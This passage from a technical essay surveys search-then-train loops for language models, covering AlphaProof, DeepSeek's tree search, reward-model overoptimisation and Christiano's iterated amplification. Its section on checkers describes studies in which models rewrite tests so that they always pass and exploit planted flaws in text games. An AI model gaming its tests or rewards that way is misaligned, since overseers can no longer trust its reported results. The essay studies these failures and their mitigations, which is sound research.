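| Search | 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of variants from the benefit of more computation. The main loop did improve the network. With 300 simulations, the final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems, and early versions could not match that even with far longer searches.

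At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. The other two, both in combinatorics, remained unsolved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every logical step of the completed proof, so an argument with a gap receives no reward, however persuasive it is. A separate final check confirms that AlphaProof's proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. If the kernel is sound and those axioms hold, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses.

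Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a problem concerns whole numbers greater than 5, and the translation mistakenly adds that they are less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such numbers. Hubert and colleagues found contradictory hypotheses of this kind in a public benchmark and corrected them. Their translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on the first attempt, including 81.3% of those in algebra but only 33.3% of those in combinatorics.

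These errors do little harm in training, since proving or disproving a mistranslated statement exercises the same skills. They matter when someone wants an answer to the original question. Experts therefore wrote the formal statements for the 2024 IMO by hand, and their attempts to formalize the fifth problem failed throughout the first day.

The translator also trained on its own translations that a checker had confirmed. It translated problems for which experts had already written Lean statements, and a version of AlphaProof with little computing time tried to prove each translation equivalent to the expert's statement. If it succeeded, the translation was added to the training data. In principle, this check could accept an irrelevant translation, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent, even if they concern different things, and a strong enough prover could prove both.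 Limiting the computing time makes this less likely when the expert's statement is hard to prove.

### Why DeepSeek's tree search stalled

DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style loop on ordinary text. It prompted its model to mark its reasoning steps, then ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, guided by a pretrained value model. It trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, then repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at inference, but that repeated training on search results did not keep improving the model.

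DeepSeek reports two difficulties with search. The first is that text branches far more than a board game. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences, while Go has 129,960 two-move openings. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations from each point, but the search could then get stuck with the best of a poor selection. The second is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that judged individual steps well. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect the answers that the next model learns from.

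The account is short, gives no scores for this experiment and cautions that the failure does not rule out the method. DeepSeek's successful training did not use tree search. The model wrote complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that passed a check. A version trained this way directly from the base model scored 77.9% on the same school competition.

AlphaProof also searches over open-ended text, so branching alone doesn't explain the difference. Lean executes each tactic, rejects the invalid ones and returns the exact goals that remain. The search can merge tactics that lead to the same state, which leaves fewer branches to explore. The target for AlphaProof's value model is also clearer, because the number of tactics left in a finished proof can be counted. In ordinary text, it is often unclear where a step ends, and a wrong step can look reasonable.

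AlphaProof and DeepSeek's tree search may also differ in their outcome signal. AlphaProof trains only on proofs that Lean has confirmed. DeepSeek doesn't mention checking its tree search's answers before training on them, although its main training relied on such checks.

*DeepSearch* (2025) reports success with tree search in ordinary mathematical text, without a formal language. It trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters and passes the results of finished answers back through the tree, so that each partial solution gets its own score. It chooses what to extend next from the whole tree instead of descending from the root each time. The paper attributes its gains to this broader exploration and to the scores for individual steps. The project differs from DeepSeek's in model size and many other ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate one cause. *DeepSearch* does show that search over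 text can help training when outcomes, and not only a pretrained value model, determine the scores inside the tree.

### Teaching a language model from searches in board games

Another option is to run the search in a domain where it already works and train the language model on the results. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a MuZero-style program for each of four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. At each position, the program ran 50 simulations and recorded its chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. The researchers replayed these moves under the real rules, discarded records that did not match, and turned the rest into written explanations. The replay rules out errors about what a move leads to, but does not show that the chosen move was best.

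The language model takes no part in the search, so this is one round of distillation rather than a loop. In the main method, the model writes its own answer after seeing only the position and the rules. A frozen teacher model, which also sees the explanation, gives probabilities for each next token of that answer, and the model learns to match them. Molfetta and colleagues compared this method with no training, with direct copying of the explanations, and with a control that used the same teacher method but took its moves from a simple rule-based player. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on games that were not used in training.

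| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Games won | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65.0% |
| Copying the explanations | 30.3 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Teacher method, rule-based player | 33.9 | 35% | 70.1% |
| Teacher method, search program | 36.6 | 45% | 75.1% |

Most of the gain did not require search. The rule-based player accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points in win rate. The win rates in the table are all multiples of five points, which suggests that they come from a small number of games.

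Larger models gained less. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 with its extended reasoning switched off, compared with 51.0 for the rule-based control. With extended reasoning switched on, it rose from 74.9 to 75.0. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. The share of games won rose by 5 to 10 points in all three conditions, but for Llama the rule-based player did equally well.

Copying the explanations helped early in training, then became less effective. Molfetta and colleagues suspect that the model was forgetting earlier skills. They also note that copying trains the model on positions the search program reaches rather than those a weaker player gets into. The teacher method reduces this mismatch because it trains the model on its own answers.

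### Checkers that accept work without a solution

Unit tests can pass even when the task is not done. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies this in training with a simple puzzle. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it receives both the solution file and the test file. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers to make it trivial, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The reward is 1 whenever the test passes. A separate score, which training does not use, compares the answer with the original puzzle.

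Suppose 1% of attempts tamper with the test and always pass, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. The filtering formula then implies that each round of exact filtering multiplies the ratio of tampering to honest attempts by ten.

| Rounds of filtering | Attempts that tamper | Attempts accepted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 55.2% | 5.0% |
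| 3 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The loop converges to a model that always tampers and solves nothing. This policy is optimal under the coded reward, and the acceptance rate rises every round. Harder puzzles speed up the process because the ratio of tampering to honest attempts is divided by the honest success rate each round. If that success rate were 1%, the ratio would grow a hundredfold per round.

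Language models already use such shortcuts often enough for a filter to select them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the rules, and automatically recorded whether a model used them. Across 12 models and four kinds of flaw, an average of 17.2% of three-game runs included at least one exploit, with averages for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. In a smaller experiment with five of the models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder, and an explicit ban reduced but did not eliminate them. Roth and colleagues did not train the models, so their figures measure how common exploits are before a filter starts selecting for them. They also counted any reading of the hidden solution file as an exploit, even if the model did not use it to win.

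A small training experiment shows the end of the process, though without a language model or a tree search. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner learned from a flawed reward for 500 episodes. Its final policy covered things up twice and delivered nothing, earning 23 points of the flawed reward and none of the true reward. A second cleaner, trained for longer with an added constraint, never covered anything up and earned 2 points of true reward. It also earned 23 points of the flawed reward, so that reward alone gave no basis for preferring its policy to the first cleaner's.

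## Language models trained on search results that a reward model scores

No checker can decide whether a summary is fair or advice is useful, so for such tasks developers train a network called a reward model to score answers, usually using comparisons that people have made. The language model then generates several answers to a prompt, developers select the one with the highest score, and training makes such answers more likely. Researchers call the selection step best-of-n sampling.

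In this version of the search-then-train loop, the reward is a learned estimate. Searching for high-scoring answers can find good ones, but it can also find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### How reward models learn to score answers

A reward model for whole answers usually learns from pairs. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The model gives each answer y a score R(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first:

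$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(y_2) - R(y_1)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to people's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. If each answer has a right-or-wrong label or a numerical rating, the reward model can learn to predict that instead.

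Other reward models score each step of a solution. Liu and colleagues explain that a step's label can record either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it is likely to contribute to a right final answer. A true but useless step scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. Expert labels are expensive, so some methods generate labels automatically. One of these, OmegaPRM, builds a tree of solutions and uses binary search to find the first error, which takes about four tests for a solution of 16 steps.

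Scoring each step often works better than scoring the whole answer for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that whole-answer rewards can do better there, and that policies may severely exploit step-level reward models because those models' scores are noisier.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

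Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score of about 2.5 but a true quality of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,024, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. As in MuZero's search through a learned model, selection favours options with large positive errors.

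Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If X is the true quality and Z the error, both normal with mean 0, an answer with score s has an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Under these assumptions, true quality always rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does. This kind of noise makes the search less effective but does not make the answers worse.

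Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers than elsewhere. This can happen when the search reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that length is good without limit, and a strong search will then find answers that are far too long.

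### What repetition does

Repeating best-of-n over several rounds makes the search much stronger than a single round does. Suppose the reward model stays fixed, no two answers tie, and distillation is exact, meaning that after each round the model writes each answer with the same probability that best-of-n gave it.

After the first round, each answer the model writes is distributed like the best of n answers from the original model. In the second round, the reward model picks the best of n such answers. This is a knockout tournament among n² original answers, and the winner is the best of all n². After k rounds, the model writes answers as if it had picked the best of

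$$N = n^k$$

answers from the original model. With n = 4 and k = 5, N is 1,024. The loop generates only 20 answers per prompt in five rounds, whereas a direct search would need 1,024. (This count leaves aside the many samples that exact distillation would need.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model has moved. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of that answer by N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that the new model writes. Under the new model, the average of ln u is −1/N, so

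$$D = \ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for N = 4 and 5.93 nats for N = 1,024. Language models can produce the same answer twice, which creates ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then an upper bound on the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and shows that best-of-n improves the average score, so the loop is a policy improvement operator for the reward model's own score.

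Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the original model's answers are sound, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly. The remaining one in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model misses, and it scores slightly above 1 although its true quality is 0. Each round keeps the highest-scoring of four answers.

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Divergence (nats) | Flawed answers | Average true quality |
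|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 64.1% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 98.3% | 0.02 |

The average score rises in every round. True quality improves for two rounds, levels off and then collapses. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see flaws in 1.6% of answers and might conclude that the method was safe.

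Exact distillation is the least realistic of the assumptions. A network that only partly learns each round's choices will move more slowly than in the table, but a network could also move faster if it learns a feature that winning answers share, such as length, and applies it to every prompt at once.

When a search chooses among single steps, selection adds up quickly even if the search is not repeated. If a solution has ten steps and the search takes the best of four candidates at each one, the divergences total 6.4 nats, more than for the best of 1,024 whole answers. This may be another reason policies exploit step-level reward models.

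### True reward against optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of answers changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and recorded the scores the gold model gave their answers.

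With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these two curves for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. The first curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). It returns to 0 at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

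Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or N of about 147. Under exact distillation, a loop with n = 4 would be close to the peak after three or four rounds and would fall below its starting score in the thirteenth. The thirteenth-round figure extrapolates far beyond the tested range. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, which corresponds to just under eight rounds.

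Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less than a smaller one, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

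One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, its top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt are noisy, but here the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which is the better answer, so the gold score also differs from the intended objective. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out this second kind of error, which includes people choosing answers that only appear to do what they want.

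Later work has found the same rise and fall with newer models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As n grew, the reward model's scores kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell.

A planted loophole can cause more extreme objective drift, to the point where a model no longer does the intended task. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. The training reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. When they tested the model without the loophole, its reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and 0.00 after two. The study is preliminary, and a planted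 loophole may be much easier to find than the flaws of a learned reward model.

### Why a small average error allows a large loss

In the example with flawed answers, the reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. It would do extremely well on almost any test that uses the original model's answers, yet after six rounds the policy is nearly worthless. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) makes the general point that a small training error in a reward model does not ensure a small loss for a policy optimised against it. The test measures error on one distribution of answers, and optimisation moves the policy to another.

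Huang and colleagues put numbers on this gap for best-of-N. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the starting policy. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the answers it selects is at most Nε². The average gap between score and true reward is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, ε² is about 0.001. The bound is 0.13 for N = 16 and about 1, the full range of quality, for N = 1,024. In the loop, N equals n^k, so each round of best-of-four doubles the bound. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

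When N is small, good answers may be too rare to appear in the sample. This risk depends on coverage, which measures how much more likely a good policy's answers are under that policy than under the starting one. Even with good coverage and the best choice of N, the loss from best-of-N can be about ε^(2/3). Another method can reduce the loss to about ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

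That method, which Huang and colleagues call inference-time pessimism, sets a threshold score and picks answers with a probability that grows with how far their scores exceed it. Always taking the highest-scoring answer instead selects the one where a scoring error is most likely. In their experiments, accuracy with inference-time pessimism stayed roughly level as the number of samples grew.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by using different measures. They measure performance by how often an answer beats one from the starting policy, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks pairs wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. When N is large, best-of-N can still exploit the reward model's errors, because the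 possible harm grows roughly in proportion to N times the ranking error.

Their remedy is to draw at random from the top 1/M of the answers instead of taking the best. No answer then becomes more than about M times as likely, however many answers the search generates. With M = 16, about 1.6% of the answers in the example are flawed and the average quality is 0.95, even after a million samples.

This protection fails over repeated rounds if each round starts from the latest policy. Keeping the top quarter each time leaves the top sixteenth of the original answers after two rounds and the top 1/1,024 after five. By then the policy's answers are all flawed, because the flawed answers make up the top 1/1,000. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the distance from the original policy.

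Accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't reliably show which reward model will hold up best. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy alone can fail to predict how far optimisation will go wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model the way developers intend to use it, for example by measuring the true quality of the answers it selects.

### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

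The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀. The policy π then maximises the average of

$$R(y) - b \,\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/b). If each round instead measures the penalty from the previous round's policy, the exponents add up. After k rounds with a fixed reward model, the result is the same as for a single round with the penalty b/k, so ten rounds weaken it tenfold.

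Even a penalty for diverging from the original policy may do little more than slow training down. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy scored higher on the small reward model at a given divergence, but its gold score did not improve, so the effect was like stopping early. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Deng and colleagues also used a small penalty, and their model still lost all its true reward.

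Early stopping requires knowing when quality peaks. The peak of the best-of-n curve depends on α and β, which the researchers could fit only because they had gold scores. A developer with a modest number of human judgements can instead watch for the point where quality stops rising. This gives one stopping point for all prompts, though quality may already have peaked on some and still be improving on others.

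Deng and colleagues restricted the direction of training instead of its length. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, which the method requires, and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they allowed changes only along those directions. With ten directions, true reward peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes through the data.

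An ensemble takes the average or lowest score from several reward models. If two reward models each independently overrate one answer in 1,000, both overrate only one answer in a million, so taking the lower score removes nearly all the flawed answers. If both models learned the same mistake from the same data, the ensemble removes none of the answers affected by it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using ensembles of reward models when the reward is fixed. In that setting, the true score typically rises for a while and then often falls. A later study combined reward models from successive rounds of training. When the models were small, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. Larger models benefited more from being combined, especially when the policy optimised the lowest of their scores.

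### Fresh labels each round

The later study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), tested whether retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers keeps the policy from exploiting it. In each round, the current policy, which had 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters again labelled them in place of people. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and the policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Most of the methods ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

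Retraining the reward model each round reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed above zero at similar divergences for policies that had restarted from the original model each round. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from every round so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

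The example with flawed answers suggests why fresh labels help. Among 2,000 answers from the original policy, about two are flawed, which is too few to teach the reward model much. After three rounds of best-of-four, about 124 in 2,000 are flawed, because the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. As in AlphaZero's self-play, overrated answers are therefore easier to correct than underrated ones.

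The choice of starting policy also mattered. When each round continued from the latest policy, as in an ordinary search-then-train loop, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward models had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. Even a better reward model cannot select good answers if the policy no longer writes any.

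Restarting from the original policy avoids this and also prevents selection from accumulating as n^k. However, each round discards what the policy had learned, so all lasting progress must come through the reward model. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies produced steady improvement on average but could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong.

Gao and colleagues had predicted in 2022 what fresh labels might achieve. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same. Adding up k copies of the reinforcement learning curve gives

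$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the final score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so returns diminish from the start. The results of Wolf and colleagues follow a similar pattern, but they are not a direct test because their most successful policies went back to the beginning each time instead of covering a new stretch.

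### Evaluators that learn from the system's own output

With a fixed reward model, an ideal loop converges to whatever answer that model scores highest. That answer may be bad, but the reward model's error stays the same throughout training, and someone can look for it. Retraining the reward model on human labels changes the evaluator, but it still learns from human judgements made outside the loop. An evaluator that learns from the system's own judgements lacks this outside input. Huang and colleagues note that a reward model can be derived from the policy itself, so this could happen in practice.

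Suppose a model writes answers in two styles, A and B, and that A is better. In each round it writes two answers and judges them itself. If the styles differ, it prefers B with probability p. If b is the share of answers in style B, the share after one round of exact distillation is

$$b' = b^2 + 2b(1-b)\,p = b + b(1-b)(2p - 1)$$

If the judge's p is fixed at 0.55, B's share grows every round until B takes over. If it is fixed at 0.45, B's share shrinks until only A is left. The starting shares don't affect which one wins, as long as both are above zero.

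Now suppose the model's preference for each style matches how often it writes in that style, so that p equals b. After seven rounds, B's share of the answers is above 98% if it started at 55%, and below 2% if it started at 45%. The loop converges on a single style in both cases, and which one depends on the starting mix, even though A is always better. The scores do not show when the loop has converged on the worse style, because by the end the model gives high scores to everything it writes.

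This example assumes the worst case for self-judgement. A model that learns to reason better may also learn to judge better, and Liu and colleagues report that the two abilities are closely related in mathematics and coding. They compared different models, however, so their finding does not show that a model becomes a better judge by training on its own verdicts.

A modest number of human judgements can change the outcome if they come early. Suppose people decide some of the comparisons between styles A and B, and choose A nine times out of ten. When 55% of the answers are in style B, people need to decide just over one comparison in nine to turn the loop back towards A, but at 90% they need to decide more than half.

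## Iterated amplification, the same loop with human judgement instead of a win condition

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a loop in which a person helps produce the answers the model learns from, rather than only deciding some of the comparisons. The loop uses no reward.

The essay describes AlphaGo Zero as a loop that converges towards a fixed point of its improvement operator, the tree search. Christiano suggests replacing the search with an operator that preserves alignment. Such an operator would turn a policy that tries to do what people want into a more capable policy that still tries to do so. Applying it repeatedly could produce a very capable system that pursues the intended objective, without anyone having written that objective down as a reward.

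Christiano notes that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, which a commenter attributes to the danger of optimising an imperfect objective. Christiano instead suggests amplifying a policy by giving it more time to think. He argues that this may make the policy both smarter and more aligned if it starts out close enough to aligned.

### One round of amplification

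*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A person, H, asks one copy of the current model, X, which design would be more useful, a second copy which would cost more, and a third what could go wrong with each. H then weighs the replies and decides. Training adjusts X to give the same decision directly, and in the next round H consults copies of the improved model.

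At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X handles simple questions, H can use its replies to answer slightly harder ones. If H consulted two copies of X each time and training reproduced H's answers perfectly, X would answer like one person after the first round, a team of three after the second and a team of 1,023 after the tenth.

H's values enter through how H combines the replies, for example in deciding how much extra cost a more useful design is worth. X is supposed to learn these judgements along with the skills. No one could answer millions of training questions by hand, so a second network, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. H′ then replaces H in producing most of the training data.

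### Whether the loop has a fixed point

At a fixed point, the model's direct answers match the answers that H gives after consulting it:

$$X = \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)$$

Some questions, such as "Will the model answer no to this question?", have no such answer. If a copy of the model answers yes, H should answer no, and if it answers no, H should answer yes, so the loop alternates forever. A model that answers yes with probability 1/2 is a fixed point, but a loop that starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 and never reaches it. Moving only halfway towards the new answer would bring it to 1/2 in one round. Christiano and his co-authors did something similar in their experiments by using a running average of X's recent weights to answer subquestions. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

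Other questions have too many fixed points. If H is unsure, asks a copy of X the same question and passes on the reply, then any answer is a fixed point.

The loop reaches a single fixed point if H always breaks a question into strictly simpler ones, answers the simplest without help and combines the same replies in the same way, and if training copies the answers exactly. The simplest questions then have their final answers after one round, questions that depend only on those have theirs after two, and so on. Correct values spread backwards from the end of a finite game in the same way.

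The quality of that fixed point depends on H. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, gave the example of a network that plays slightly better Go the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let the second run on from there, and repeat. If the original network would have stopped improving at some level, the whole series stops there too, because the procedure never uses the result of a game. Christiano agrees that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expects people with that much time to reach good enough answers.

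### How errors add up over the rounds

Christiano argues by induction that every later model is aligned, because the first model is aligned and each round preserves alignment. If each round preserves alignment only to within an error e, the total error after k rounds can be as large as ke unless something corrects it.

Let m be the percentage of the model's answers that H would reject after full consideration. Suppose each distillation adds e percentage points to m, and each amplification first removes a share c of the error already there. Then

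$$m_{k+1} = (1-c)\,m_k + e$$

If each round adds one percentage point of error (e = 1) and none is corrected (c = 0), the error reaches 50% after 50 rounds. If each round also removes a fifth of the existing error (c = 0.2), the error levels off at e/c, which is 5%.

Alex Mennen, who argued that self-play corrects a Go program's overrated positions, applied the same reasoning to iterated amplification. Mennen thinks it may be impossible to stop distillation from losing some alignment, but that some loss is acceptable if the next amplification corrects the problems each distillation causes. In the formula, correction and damage balance when the error reaches e/c.

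The condition is about the kind of error as well as its size, because H cannot correct mistakes H cannot see. The third column of figures below assumes that a tenth of each round's new error is invisible to H. The last column assumes that amplification makes the existing error a tenth larger.

| Rounds | No correction | A fifth removed | A fifth of visible error removed | Error grows by a tenth |
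|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 25% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 100% |

A developer who measured only the visible error would see it level off at 4.5%, while the remaining error kept growing by 0.1 percentage points per round.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists the case in the last column, where amplification amplifies errors, among the obstacles that might defeat his approach. Breaking a question into parts can make errors more likely. If an answer is right only when three replies are all right, and each reply is independently wrong 1% of the time, the answer is wrong about 3% of the time. Asking several copies the same question can make errors less likely. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right 98.8% of the time. But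 copies of one model, like the members of an ensemble, may share their mistakes.

The induction also needs a definition of alignment that covers more than good behaviour so far. A model may behave well only because it lacks the power to do harm, and a more capable successor may not share that limit. Christiano has confirmed that by "aligned" he also means that a model will assess its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, and so on up the chain. This makes the induction valid but demands much more of the first model. The size of each step is also hard to choose. Small steps make each successor easier to assess but require more rounds. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives is about 90% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000.

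### Experiments with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. X had to follow an item through repeated shuffles, evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify which tree in a forest a point belongs to. A hand-written program replaced H. It broke each question into parts and could look up basic facts, such as where one shuffle moves an item.

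In the first task, X learned where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle of 64 items. For five repetitions, the program queries X for the item's position after two, queries it again for where two more repetitions move an item from that position, and looks up the result of the fifth. Questions about two or three repetitions need only lookups, so X can learn those first. X can then help answer questions about four to seven repetitions, and so on, reaching 63 in five stages.

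X learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps than a network trained on correct answers and about twice as much computation per question. That network learned from tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that broke up the questions. H′ learned the program's method from those calls and broke up the remaining questions itself. Needing so few calls would have mattered a great deal if a person had done the program's job. According to the paper, realistic tasks will probably need many more examples.

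The results also illustrate both halves of Mennen's condition. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, so distillation lost some accuracy. With X's help, the amplified system could answer questions one stage harder, though slightly less accurately than X answered those of the previous stage. If distillation added an independent 1% chance of error at each of the five stages, and each answer relied on two answers from the stage below, X would get about 27% of the hardest questions wrong. In the experiment, errors did not build up enough to stop X from learning the tasks. One possible reason is that networks learn a consistent rule more easily than scattered mistakes, so X may not reproduce some of the errors in its training targets.

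Finding distances is the most demanding test of convergence, because the program calls X on the same question it is trying to answer. To find the first step from one point towards another, it gets a suggestion from X and compares it with either a second suggestion or a random neighbour. It discards any suggestion that is not a neighbour of the starting point. If both are neighbours, it keeps the one that X estimates to be closer to the destination. These estimates are bootstrapped, but X learned this task too, probably helped by a lookup that is always correct about whether two points are neighbours.

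The set-up left the hardest assumptions untested. A program broke up the questions in a fixed way, so the experiments did not test whether people can do the same for real problems, or whether a network could learn their less orderly methods. The tasks had definite right answers and involved no value judgements, so the experiments could measure accuracy but not whether a person's values survive the loop. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask. Christiano and colleagues could choose suitable questions from the start, but in a realistic task the designers would have to construct them. Limited coverage could then cause the same problems as it does for learned value functions.

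### Unaided answers in place of a winner

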